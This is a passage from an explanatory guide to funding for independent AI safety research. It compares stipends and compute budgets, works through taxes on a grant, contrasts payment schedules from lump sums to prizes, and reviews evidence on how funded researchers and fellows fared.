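In 2026, people at the same career stage could also apply for fellowships, several of which paid more. MATS, a non-profit that pairs new researchers with mentors, raised its rates during the year (*Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*). Constellation, a non-profit research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra fellowship. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week for four months, and the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page gives the same rate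 for rolling applications. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* mentions a monthly stipend and computing support, but no amounts.

| Award or programme | Stipend per month | Computing per month | Also provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Smith, LTFF | $6,667 | None listed | None listed |
| Tamsin Leake, LTFF | $5,000 | None listed | None listed |
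| Yuxiao Li, LTFF | $5,833, if for six months | $1,667, if for six months | None listed |
| MATS, Summer 2026 | About $5,400 | About $4,300 | Housing, meals, travel |
| MATS, Autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 | Housing, meals, travel |
| MATS, Winter 2027 | $6,400 | Up to $16,000 on technical tracks | Housing, meals, travel, office |
| MATS extension, 6–12 months | $7,680 | Continued support | Mentoring |
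| Astra | $8,400 | Up to $15,000 | Mentoring, workplace in Berkeley |
| Anthropic Fellows | About $16,700 | About $15,000 | Benefits, shared office |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Not stated | Not stated | Workspace in Berkeley, mentoring |

MATS is more generous than its stipend alone suggests. Its Winter 2027 rate is slightly below Smith's, but MATS also covers housing and food, which Smith had to pay for himself. If those cost $2,500 a month, the MATS package is worth about $8,900 a month. Smith's rate is several years old, and prices have risen since.

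Anthropic pays two and a half times as much as Smith received. Its weekly rate comes to about $200,000 over a full year, which under the LTFF's rule would be appropriate for someone who could earn $286,000 in industry. Anthropic has another reason to pay well, because the fellowship helps it recruit. More than 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received full-time job offers from the company. A charity funding independent work doesn't get this benefit, so an applicant who cites Anthropic's rate probably won't persuade a small fund to match it.

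MATS and Astra are better guides to what non-profits pay. Judging by what they pay, $6,000 to $8,500 a month is an ordinary request from a researcher who must also pay for housing in an expensive city. Someone living in a cheaper place will find that amount harder to justify, particularly if the funder compares requests with local salaries, as the LTFF did.

### Why computing costs more, and what credits are worth

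MATS's computing allowance has grown much faster than its stipend. Fellows in the summer of 2026 had $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks, less than their $15,000 stipend. Those on technical tracks in the Winter 2027 programme can spend up to $16,000 a month, or about $44,000 over a programme of nearly the same length. At that limit, a fellow's computing costs two and a half times as much as their stipend. Many fellows may not spend that much, and the increase may partly reflect MATS having more money.

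Larger models are one reason that costs rise. In 2023 the LTFF paid for four months of interpretability research on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about a quarter of a gigabyte and runs on a laptop. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes in the same format. An A100, a processor that researchers often rent, has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model requires two of them or some form of compression. Results from small models may not hold for large ones, and researchers have to rent the bigger machines to find out.

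A single experiment can be cheap. *Scaling a causal LLM interpretability result to larger models*, a proposal on Manifund, asks for about $1,200 to $1,500 to repeat an earlier finding on larger models. It budgets $500 to $800 for roughly 250 to 400 hours on an A100 or similar GPU, at $1.50 to $2 an hour. Another $500 is for reruns, debugging and a second model in case the first result is ambiguous, and $150 is for storage. The cost is low because the researcher runs existing models and does not train any. The budget is a good example for other applicants because a reviewer can check each figure and see what the grant would buy.

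At $2 an hour, Li's $10,000 would buy 5,000 hours on one such processor, enough to run it continuously for almost seven months. The same amount would pay for about seven experiments like the one on Manifund. Someone training many sparse autoencoders on a large model could spend it much sooner, because training takes repeated runs and the activations take up a lot of storage.

Some companies offer computing credits that can be spent only on the company's own service. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered people doing safety research on open-weight models up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, and an open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The company's suggested topics included safeguards that survive further training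 and how narrow training can change a model's behaviour more broadly.

The credits could be worth close to their face value for a project on one of those topics, but they may be worth much less for other projects. Suppose a researcher planned to spend $10,000 on computing and could move half that work to Tinker. A grant of $50,000 in credits would free $5,000 of her cash. She might find good uses for the other $45,000 in credits, but she had not thought those uses worth paying for. An interpretability researcher would also need to check whether Tinker lets her read a model's activations, since a tool built for training may not.

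Compute credits can't pay rent, so a researcher with $50,000 in credits and no stipend still needs a job, which leaves less time to use them. The credits may also expire, or the provider may change its prices. Providers benefit from offering credits because they introduce researchers to the product and, if the provider has spare machines, cost it less than their list price. Applicants should list credits separately from cash in a budget and say which costs they replace, so that another funder doesn't pay for the same computing.

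### A six-month budget in the United States

The following budget is for an imaginary interpretability researcher who is single, has no children and lives in Texas, which has no state income tax. The stipend and computing lines match Li's award, and the other prices are illustrative.

| Line | Six months |
|---|---|
| Living stipend, before tax | $35,000 |
| Computing | $10,000 |
| Software and paid model access | $1,200 |
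| Desk in a shared office | $1,800 |
| Travel to one conference | $1,800 |
| Contingency, about 10% of the four lines above | $1,500 |
| Sponsor's fee, 5% of the award | $2,700 |
| Total award | $54,000 |

If the tax authorities treat her as self-employed, she can deduct her research costs. If she spends all the money budgeted for them, she owes tax only on the $35,000.

She first owes self-employment tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health schemes for older people. She pays both the employee's and the employer's halves, which together are 15.3% of 92.35% of her profit, or $4,945.

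She also owes income tax. For 2026, she subtracts half of her self-employment tax and the $16,100 standard deduction, which leaves $16,427 of taxable income. She pays 10% on the first $12,400 and 12% on the rest, for a total of $1,723.

That calculation assumes she earns nothing else all year, but many career changers will have spent the other six months in a job. If she earned $50,000 from that job, those wages would use up her standard deduction and the lowest tax band, and the stipend would add $5,506 to her income tax.

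| | Grant is her only income that year | She also earns $50,000 in a job |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Self-employment tax | −$4,945 | −$4,945 |
| Federal income tax due to the stipend | −$1,723 | −$5,506 |
| Health insurance at $600 a month | −$3,600 | −$3,600 |
| Retirement saving, 5% of stipend | −$1,750 | −$1,750 |
| Left to live on | $22,982 | $19,199 |
| Per month | $3,830 | $3,200 |

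An award of $54,000 therefore leaves her between $3,200 and $3,830 a month for rent, food and everything else. Self-employed people can often deduct their health premiums and a share of their business income, which could save her about $700 in the first case and $2,000 in the second. On a low income she may also qualify for help with her premiums. But in California she would owe state income tax as well.

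The result also depends on how the grant is classified. Self-employment tax applies to income from a trade or business, including payment for services. A fellowship that supports someone's own research and requires no services in return is generally subject to income tax but not self-employment tax. If her stipend counted as such a fellowship and the sponsor paid her research bills directly, she would have about $4,600 a month in the first case instead of $3,830.

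That classification has a drawback if the sponsor sends her the research money as well. Someone who is not running a business may be unable to deduct computing and travel expenses. She could then owe income tax on the $16,300 meant for research, almost $2,000 in the first case. Before she finalizes the budget, she should ask the sponsor how it will report the payment and whether it can pay large bills itself.

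### Asking for too little or too much

People who ask for too little have often treated the stipend as take-home pay. If the researcher in Texas needed another $1,000 a month, or $6,000 over the grant, and also had the $50,000 job, she would have to ask for about $9,200 more to have $6,000 left after tax. She would also need slightly more to cover the sponsor's fee.

Others leave out a cost because they expect a cheaper proposal to have a better chance. This can work, since evaluators notice good value. Zhang and colleagues counted it in Miles's favour that he asked for much less than he could have earned elsewhere. But he had other work to show and a fund that had supported him for years. A newcomer who runs out of money in the fourth month will have to find paid work and may leave the project only two-thirds done. At the LTFF, an applicant who asked for too little could not count on a manager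 to correct the mistake.

Asking for too much money can get a good proposal rejected. One LTFF manager said they compared each application with a typical grant that only just met the fund's standard. If the application cost three times as much, it had to be better than three of those grants. A researcher who doubles a stipend to leave room for bargaining therefore doubles the standard the project must meet, and the manager may reject it without bargaining.

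Applicants also ask for too much when they copy a fellowship's computing allowance. MATS can offer up to $16,000 a month because it expects different fellows to need different amounts. Someone applying alone should be able to say how many hours each experiment will take and what an hour costs. If the estimate is very uncertain, it makes sense to request a small amount for a first experiment and list the cost of a larger one separately. This also suits funders that use the S-Process, whose evaluators value each part of a request separately.

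Applicants with several requests pending should say what they will do if more than one succeeds. One biosecurity researcher asked the LTFF for a year's stipend, then found most of the money elsewhere while the fund was considering the application. The researcher then asked only for the difference, and the LTFF paid $17,000.

A careful budget can still turn out too large. Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 from the LTFF towards nine months of a master's degree at Stanford, which let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs. Zhang and colleagues report that he finished in March instead of June and did not need the whole amount, which saved the fund some money.

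## When is the money paid, and what must be shown for it?

AI safety funders use five payment schedules: a lump sum in advance, regular instalments, tranches released as the researcher meets milestones, monthly payments in arrears, and a prize awarded once the work exists. The researcher bears the least risk with a lump sum and the most with a prize. Even a researcher with a generous grant can miss a rent payment, because rent is due on fixed dates and many funders don't pay that way.

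To see how much the payment schedule matters, suppose a researcher has a twelve-month budget of £60,000 and spends £5,000 a month on living costs and research.

### Lump sums

The Foresight Institute usually pays its AI safety grants in one lump sum. On those terms, the researcher starts with £60,000 and still has £30,000 halfway through. If she gives up after two months, the funder will have to recover the remaining £50,000 from her. She bears the risk that the work takes longer than planned, and two extra months would cost her £10,000.

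A lump sum can raise a researcher's tax bill. In the United States, most individuals owe income tax on money for the year they receive it, so a full year's stipend that arrives in July may all count as that year's income, on top of any wages from a job earlier in the year.

A grantee will probably also have to write reports. Foresight's grantees report twice a year on how they have used the money and what they have achieved, compared with milestones agreed at the start. Successful applicants in the grantmaking.ai round promised brief public updates every quarter until their projects ended. Since anyone can read those updates, they may also help a researcher seeking another grant, or hurt one whose project has stalled.

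### Regular instalments

Fellowships typically pay monthly, as Constellation does with its Astra fellows. If the researcher in the example receives £5,000 at the start of each month, she is never out of pocket, and the funder never pays more than a month in advance. If one payment is six weeks late and the rest are on time, she is short by at most £5,000.

A researcher paid in instalments has less protection if the funder withdraws. If that happens at the end of the fourth month of a year-long grant, she has nothing left, while a researcher who received a lump sum has enough for another eight months.

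OpenAI (2026) also pays a monthly stipend in its Safety Fellowship, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. It expects each fellow to produce a substantial piece of research by the end, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems). By then it will have paid most or all of the stipend, so it can withhold little from a fellow who produces nothing. Fellows presumably work hard for other reasons, such as the hope of a job or a good reference.

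### Reports and conditions

Suppose a researcher agreed to test a method on three language models by June but has tested only two by then. If she has received a lump sum from Foresight, she explains the delay in her next report and keeps the money. Another funder might release the next payment once she submits any report, so an honest account of the two tests would be enough. A stricter funder would withhold the payment until she had tested the third model.

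Milestone-based funding includes both payments made once the researcher submits a report and payments made only if she achieves a specified result. The risks to her are quite different, because anyone can write a report on time, but whether she can achieve the result depends on what it is.

According to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, Ian Kahn received $35,000 in 2026 to study corrigibility, which roughly means an AI system's disposition to help people stay in control of it and correct it. He is building a benchmark for corrigibility and will try to train existing models to be more corrigible. A funder could attach any of four kinds of milestone to a project like this.

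| Kind of milestone | Possible example | What the funder would check | What could go wrong for the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Run the benchmark on five models by March | Records of the runs | Illness, or a shortage of computing |
| Product | Publish the benchmark with its scoring rules | Whether it exists and works | A dispute about its quality |
| Result | Train a model that scores higher than the original | The two sets of scores | The training method may not work |
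| Decision | Decide, once the benchmark is ready, whether to pay for the training | The evidence so far | The funder may stop despite good work |

The researcher largely controls activities and products, but a result depends on whether her idea is right. If payment depends on a result, she could do excellent work, discover that the method fails and receive nothing. A decision milestone, or go/no-go point, also lets the funder end the project after a disappointing finding, but the funder will normally have paid for the work that led to it.

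### Tranches

For larger projects that last several years, the Foresight Institute may pay in tranches. Under its 2025 terms, each later tranche depends on the grantee completing the previous milestones, reporting on them and spending the money wisely. Its *Secure AI Grant* page sets a looser condition, making later payments "contingent on progress". The difference could matter to a grantee who has tested two of the three models her milestone requires, since she has made progress but has not completed the milestone. Before signing, she should ask which standard applies and who will judge whether she has met it.

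Foresight will not pay most independent researchers in instalments, because their projects are too short. Its grants start at around $10,000, and it would normally pay a six-month stipend as a lump sum.

If the researcher in the example receives £30,000 at the start and is due another £30,000 after six months, she has enough money throughout as long as the second payment comes on time. If it comes six weeks late, she faces a gap of £7,500. She may have to wait even if she has met the milestone, for instance because the reviewer is busy or wants a second opinion. If she keeps working while she waits and the funder then refuses to pay, she loses the £7,500 for good.

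She could prepare for the delay by saving part of the first tranche, but she would have to cut her spending by a quarter, or £1,250 a month. It would be easier for the funder to pay more of the grant up front. With a first tranche of £37,500 and a second of £22,500, the same delay would leave no gap.

Splitting the grant into smaller payments does not help. With four payments of £15,000, a six-week delay still leaves the researcher £7,500 short, and any of the three later payments could be late.

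### Monthly arrears at the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pays Alignment Project grants monthly in arrears. Recipients must first submit "milestone-based reporting", according to AISI's *How to apply*. AISI will consider one payment in advance only in exceptional circumstances.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry to which AISI belongs, has published a model agreement for the projects it funds itself. The agreement includes a table to be filled in with each month's deliverables, the amount due and the payment date or milestone. The recipient does the work, pays for it and submits a claim by the tenth working day of the following month. DSIT must be satisfied that the recipient has delivered the activities and paid for them in full, and it pays within 30 days of approving the claim. Other funders in the coalition may set different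 terms.

If the researcher in the example had to finance this herself, she would spend £5,000 in the first month and another £5,000 while waiting for the first payment, leaving her £10,000 out of pocket. This assumes, for simplicity, that she reports on the last day of each month, the funder approves the report at once and the money arrives 30 days later. Until the project ended, each payment would reduce the gap to £5,000 and the next month's spending would bring it back to £10,000. The last payment would arrive a month after the project ended.

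The real timetable could be slower. If she submitted her first claim two weeks after the month ended and DSIT took a week to approve it, she might spend about £13,400 before receiving anything. Even on the simpler timetable, a six-week delay to one payment would increase the gap to £15,000.

Someone without savings would have to borrow what AISI owed her. At 20% annual interest, this would cost her about £1,500 over the project, or 2.5% of the grant, and AISI does not list interest as an eligible cost. An advance of £10,000, which AISI could deduct from the final claims, would remove the gap. An applicant who qualifies for the exception should therefore ask for an advance of at least two months' spending.

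Under DSIT's agreement, a researcher who has not done the month's work can't expect to be paid for it just because she has reported the delay. This is stricter than AISI's guidance for applicants, which suggests that payment depends only on submitting a report. If the table for March lists an experiment and she has run it, she has delivered the activity even if the result did not support her hypothesis. But if the table commits her to a particular finding and the experiment doesn't produce it, she may not be paid.

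AISI treats the standard terms as non-negotiable, but the deliverables differ between projects. The best time to make sure they are achievable is while AISI is helping shortlisted applicants with their plans.

The monthly payments are not entirely secure either. If a recipient cannot complete the project, AISI holds a formal review, after which the funder may end the grant or ask for a partial refund unless there are valid reasons. In its model agreement, DSIT also shortened the notice for ending a grant without fault from three months to 30 working days, or about six weeks. That is a substantial part of the four to six months AISI recommends for projects it funds directly, but it is not long to find another income. When a project ends, the recipient submits a final report and AISI checks whether the project achieved all the agreed outcomes.

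### Could someone without an institution hold an Alignment Project grant?

Someone without a legal entity could apply to the Alignment Project but would not normally hold the grant. AISI's documents are not entirely consistent about this. *How to apply* invites applications from independent teams, but AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires applicants to name an academic institution, non-profit or company and give its legal registration number. AISI also told applicants that they counted as affiliated with an organisation only if they had an employment contract there for the whole grant period, which excluded most PhD students as lead applicants.

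AISI relaxed its position after a webinar in August 2025, saying that independent researchers were welcome and that it would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the grant. So a researcher did not necessarily have to find a host before applying. It is less clear how this pairing was meant to fit the employment rule. The host might have hired the researcher, or one of its own employees might have led the project with the researcher as a collaborator. Collaborators did not need an affiliation, and AISI allowed them to work as individual consultants.

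A host can also solve the cash-flow problem by employing the researcher and paying her every month while it waits for the government's money. A university can easily afford this, but a small charity may not be able to. On the simplified timetable above, a £50,000 grant over six months would leave the host almost £17,000 out of pocket. The host might instead pay the researcher only after DSIT has paid the host, in which case she bears the whole delay, plus any added by the host's accounts department. DSIT also holds the host responsible for any repayment, even of money it has already passed on to others, so a cautious host may want a contract that lets it recover money from the researcher.

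Public research money can go to an individual without a host. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a member of the Alignment Project's coalition, has a standard agreement for research grants to individuals (ARIA, 2024). The agreement includes a schedule of project activities and agreed outputs, so individuals who hold a grant themselves still have to say what they will produce.

The Alignment Project is now closed, but AISI uses its payment terms elsewhere. According to AISI's *Grants* page, the Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 to researchers at academic institutions and non-profits, also pays monthly in arrears against milestone-based reports. AISI expects to offer further academic grants, and applicants should probably plan to be paid in arrears.

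### Prizes for finished work

A prize, or retroactive funding, pays for research that already exists. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supported Kahn, combines prizes with ordinary grants. It began in 2026 with money from Peter McCluskey. Max Harms, a researcher at the non-profit MIRI, runs it as a volunteer, and Oliver Habryka's organisation hosts it and makes the final decision on payments.

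In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), Harms planned to give away at least $200,000 during the year, about half in advance and half in prizes. He scheduled $40,000 of prizes for the end of September and at least $60,000 for mid-December. Nobody has to apply for a prize. Harms looks for good work himself and invites people to suggest research, including their own. The same work can win more than once.

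Harms expected to pay $5,000 to $35,000 for each advance grant. Recipients should start work in 2026, but he accepts that results may not come until 2027. More than 100 people applied in the first round, asking for about $2.5 million in total. Harms funded eight applications, for a total of $132,000. The smallest grant was $1,500, for a physician's pilot study of AI systems that override people's decisions for their own good. The largest was Kahn's, at $35,000. The deadline for the second round was 31 October.

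Harms hopes that a grant will get a project started and that prizes will then support it more fully. This is much safer for the researcher than relying on prizes alone, but it still leaves her with considerable risk. A $35,000 grant is worth about £26,000, which would pay for the first five months of the £60,000 project. If she relied on prizes for the rest, she would be risking £34,000 of her own money, compared with the whole £60,000 if she had no grant.

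An earlier contest run by AI Alignment Awards, on corrigibility and another alignment problem, received 118 submissions. Seven won prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, five received $1,000 each and the other 106 received nothing. The average payment was less than $1,000 per submission.

Entrants did better in a contest on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people submitted 30 proposals, and eight of the entrants shared $70,000. That averages $2,800 per entrant, which is reasonable pay for a week or two of work but not for a year. Contests like these suit short projects by people who have another income.

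Harms gives several reasons for using prizes. He can judge a finished paper more reliably than a proposal, researchers don't have to write an application, and a public award draws attention to good ideas. He also thinks prizes sometimes buy more research effort per dollar than grants do. He may be right, but much of that extra effort would come from people who win nothing, and people who can't afford to work unpaid may never enter.

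Harms is the fund's only manager, so a researcher who works for a prize also depends on his judgement. He has shown some willingness to reward people who disagree with him. In a comment under *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, he said he had already set aside prize money for a critic of corrigibility. But he can't guarantee that the fund will still exist when a long project is finished.

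An investor could take over some of the researcher's risk. Harms would like to see investors pay researchers' costs now in return for a share of any later prize, an arrangement similar to an impact certificate. If an investor put up the full £60,000, the researcher would be as safe as with a lump-sum grant. But it is hard to see why an investor would do so at current prize levels, since £60,000 is about $80,000 and Harms promised at least $100,000 for all the 2026 prizes combined. The arrangement is more plausible for a project that costs a few thousand pounds.

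The following table compares the schedules for the same £60,000 project. The arrears case is for a researcher with no host to cover the delay.

| Schedule | Most the funder pays ahead of the work | Most the researcher is out of pocket if payments are on time | Most she is out of pocket if one payment is six weeks late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | £60,000 | £0 | £0, if she waits for the money before starting |
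| Monthly instalments in advance | £5,000 | £0 | £5,000 |
| Two equal tranches | £30,000 | £0 | £7,500 |
| Monthly arrears | £0 | £10,000 | £15,000 |
| Prize | £0 | £60,000 | £60,000 |

With arrears, she should eventually recover the £10,000, unless the funder rejects a claim. With a prize, she may never recover anything.

### Renewals and extensions

A researcher with a six-month lump sum may have no milestones in her agreement, but she will need something to show when she applies for the next grant. Logan Smith, for instance, received money from the LTFF every six months for two years. He would have received the same amounts at the same intervals if the fund had promised him the money in four tranches at the outset.

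He would have had more security, however, because a funder that promises a tranche has committed to pay it if the researcher meets the milestone. When considering a renewal, a funder can turn down good work because a stronger applicant has appeared or because donations have fallen, as the LTFF's did at the end of 2022.

Renewal has an advantage for exploratory research, because the funder can consider everything the researcher has done. If she abandoned her original plan in the second month and found something more interesting, she can present that. Under a tranche agreement, she might first have to persuade the funder to change the milestone.

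But she has to apply long before the grant ends. Foresight, for example, has quarterly deadlines and aims to decide within eight weeks of each one. To have an answer by the end of a six-month grant, a researcher must apply by the end of the fourth month. Depending on when her grant starts, the last deadline she can use may come little more than a month into it, when she has hardly any results. If the decision is then six weeks late, she faces the same £7,500 gap as someone waiting for a late tranche.

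A fellowship extension works similarly. A MATS fellow receives about $17,600 over the Winter 2027 programme and can then apply for an extension worth between $46,000 and $92,000, depending on its length. The original stipend does not depend on a particular result, but a fellow who wants to stay has roughly twelve weeks to produce work that justifies the larger sum. This favours a project with something to show by the third month over one that may take a year to succeed or fail.

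Small first grants can serve a similar purpose for the funder. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, Harms notes that it is easier to give someone more money later than to give them less. He paid $3,000 to Ben Saudek, an undergraduate who wants to train a model to be corrigible, while Kahn received almost twelve times as much for a project with a similar aim. Harms has not promised Saudek a second payment, but if Saudek applies for one, Harms will have seen what he did with the first.

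## How well have unconditional stipends worked?

Nobody has measured whether unconditional stipends produce more or better research than other kinds of funding. The evidence is one outside evaluation of early LTFF grants, the fund's own comments on its grantees, and surveys of former fellows. These sources describe some clear successes, several failures and many grants whose results an outsider can't trace.

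### The LTFF's grantees of 2018 and 2019

Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up what had become of the grants the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. At least two years had passed, so most grantees had had time to produce something. He searched for each grant on Google and two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and judged whether it had achieved the purpose the fund gave for it, or something of similar value. He wanted a quick assessment, so he contacted few of the people involved. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

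| Outcome | Grants | Funding | Share of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, went at least as well as expected. If the six that Sempere couldn't judge had all succeeded, the figure would be 74%. Sempere referred to a success rate of 30% to 40%, which is closer to the share of the money that went to successful grants than to the share of grants that succeeded. Part of him found that rate disappointing, but he thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few large successes.

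The six grants with no traceable results averaged $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest. Sempere at first took the lack of visible results as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he learned that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A funder who decided renewals by web search would have made the same mistake.

Sempere published only two of his individual assessments, both of grants that didn't pay for research. He rated a $39,000 grant for Robert Miles's videos on AI safety as more successful than expected. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000, but Sempere added that nobody knew how many viewers had become researchers or donors as a result. He rated a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow as successful as expected, relying largely on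 its organiser's account. He kept the other assessments private because a mistaken public verdict could harm someone who had taken a reasonable risk, so readers can't check how he sorted the researchers.

He noticed that grantees who had already done similar work performed much better. Replying to a reader, he added that most individuals doing research had done well, and that the others seemed to have had vaguer plans. That would support agreeing on a plan in advance, but he suspected he might be calling plans vague because he knew they had failed. He had also seen only the fund's published summaries, not the applications.

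### The fund's own accounts

The LTFF's managers knew more about their grantees than Sempere did. Zhang and colleagues describe the results of several grants made in 2023 and early 2024. Joshua Clymer, who received $1,500 to rent processors, published a paper and a benchmark. He found that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks did not naturally follow them on hard ones, even when they could probably have produced the right answers. Gabriel Mukobi produced several publications during his funded master's degree and got into four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to.

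Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to turn their online research into academic papers. When the fund reported on the grant, two preprints were available, but as far as Linchuan Zhang knew, no conference or journal had published either. Whether the grant succeeded depends on whether preprints count as academic papers.

These are favourable examples. Zhang and colleagues chose seven grants out of 141 to highlight because they were interesting, and hoped the examples would help donors decide whether to give. Another 38 grantees, who received about $1.3 million in total, asked the fund to publish their reports anonymously or not at all. Some had good reasons, such as work on biological threats, but outsiders can't follow up on those grants.

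Even the managers often couldn't tell whether a grant had been worth the money. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, Zhang discusses a $200,000 grant to three programmers who built Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. He had doubts about the grant when he recommended it and later felt really good about it, but by June 2023 he was more confused about its value, although the team was working well. He was also unsure, in hindsight, how happy to be about a $71,000 stipend for someone studying the regulation of prediction markets.

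Oliver Habryka was more confident about the grants to Alexander Turner. He had doubts about Turner's research directions, but thought the grants were probably among the best the LTFF had made in recent years. If the fund had paid Turner only to pursue directions Habryka favoured, Turner might have done different and less useful work.

### The sparse autoencoder grants

The LTFF's most prominent research success involved sparse autoencoders. A language model's activations are hard to read because one number may respond to several unrelated things, such as French text and computer code. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild each activation accurately as the sum of only a few components from a large set. Many of the components it learns match a single recognisable concept.

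Logan Smith's six-monthly LTFF stipends came to $160,000 over two years. He was living on them when he and his collaborators used this method to find highly interpretable components in language models. The fund also supported Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of their 2023 paper. Anthropic published similar research the same year. In 2024 it strengthened one such component in a version of its Claude model, which then kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

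Zhang, who wrote up the grant, had the impression that research on sparse autoencoders, both at Anthropic and by independent researchers, included some of the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability in 2023. He acknowledged that he was not an expert in the field. He also believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the independent researchers the LTFF had funded.

An unnamed senior figure in technical AI safety read a private draft and strongly disagreed. This person considered Anthropic's work much more valuable because, although the two groups had published at around the same time, Anthropic had provided enough evidence to convince other researchers that the method was worth extending, and the independent paper had not settled the question. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and said he lacked the expertise to judge.

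If the critic is right, the field would have learned most of the same things without the grants, since Anthropic would have published anyway. The grants could still have been good value. Similar findings from two groups are more believable than findings from one, and the fund probably could not have known what Anthropic was about to publish when it first paid Smith. The hiring suggests that the researchers were good, but it also means the fund helped train staff for an AI company, which donors who value independence may not have intended.

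The case offers some support for leaving researchers free to change direction. The fund listed the purpose of Smith's stipend as building language-model tools to help alignment researchers with feedback and writing, which is quite different from work on sparse autoencoders. A milestone based on that description would have tied his funding to the wrong project. But the description may cover only one of his grants, and he might have persuaded a funder to change the milestone.

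By early 2024 the LTFF had raised its standard for interpretability grants, partly because these advances had attracted other funders and employers to the subject. Researchers have since become less confident in sparse autoencoders, so the work might seem less impressive today.

### Where fellows end up

Fellowships also pay people whether or not their research succeeds, and some survey their alumni. But these programmes also provide mentoring, and often housing and an office, so good results would not show that a stipend alone is enough.

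The most informative published survey is *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024). It surveyed roughly 157 alumni of the first four MATS cohorts in early to mid-2024, and 72 (46%) responded. Of those, 78%, or about 56 people, were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, either in a job or independently. The share of all alumni doing so would be 36% if every non-respondent had left the field, and 90% if they had all stayed.

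MATS now advertises a similar figure, stating in a 2026 call for applicants that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded active start-ups in the field. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay reached a similar result for nine fellowships from more than 600 alumni profiles. However, he counted only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who had left the field may have been less likely to mention it. He produced the figures quickly, with help from AI tools, and regards them as rough.

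Counting jobs in AI safety also requires judging what each job is for. One of the MATS alumni who said their work was improving AI capabilities described it as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". People would disagree about whether this is a success or a failure for a safety programme.

MATS ran a newer survey in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. An unsigned analysis of it gives inconsistent employment figures, so the publication figures are more useful. About three-quarters of respondents from cohorts 4 to 7 had published something since the programme, compared with about a third of those from cohort 8, the most recent. Keener alumni were more likely to respond, and later cohorts may differ in other ways. Still, the difference suggests that a funder who counts publications soon after a programme ends will miss much of what the researchers eventually produce.

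### What would have happened without the money?

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 fellowships and courses. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the surveys behind their claims, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began.

She pointed out that 30% of MATS alumni had told the programme they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might well have entered alignment research anyway. The stipend seems to have mattered to many of the other 70%, and the 30% figure may be too high, since it is easier to say yes in a survey than to live for three months without pay.

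Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants just above a programme's admission cutoff with those just below it. If a programme scores applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone above 80, those with 81 are probably much like those with 79. If many more of the accepted group are in the field 18 months later, the programme probably caused the difference. The outcomes are mostly public, so a researcher could collect them without another survey, provided the programme had a legal basis for using the application data.

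To have a good chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 65% in the share of people who stay in the field, a study would need about 170 people in each group. Most cohorts are smaller than that, so programmes would have to pool their data. Even with enough data, a job counts as a gain for the field only if the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied that the programme mainly tries to get strong people into safety careers faster. He said Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them. He welcomed independent evaluation in principle, but doubted that general evaluation experts could do it without help from people who understand AI safety strategy. His answer is reasonable but incomplete, because whether MATS speeds up careers depends on what participants would have done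 without it. Comparing them with people who narrowly missed a place could test this.

The LTFF could also have run a comparison. It raised its funding standard at the end of 2022, so someone with access to its scores could compare applicants it rejected after that with similar applicants it funded earlier in 2022, though nobody appears to have done so. The comparison would be imperfect because the job market also changed in 2023, but it would be more informative than a collection of success stories.

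A success rate is also a poor measure of a portfolio in which a few grants may produce most of the value. If 22 grants each produce one unit of value and a 23rd produces 100, the 23rd accounts for 82% of the total. A fund that makes that grant and gets nothing from half of the others still produces much more value than a fund that rejects it and succeeds with everything else. But a fund could use this argument to excuse almost any number of failures, since a large success might still come. To support the argument, the fund has to identify the grant that produced the large success, and the dispute over sparse autoencoders shows that this can be hard even years later.

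### Living from grant to grant

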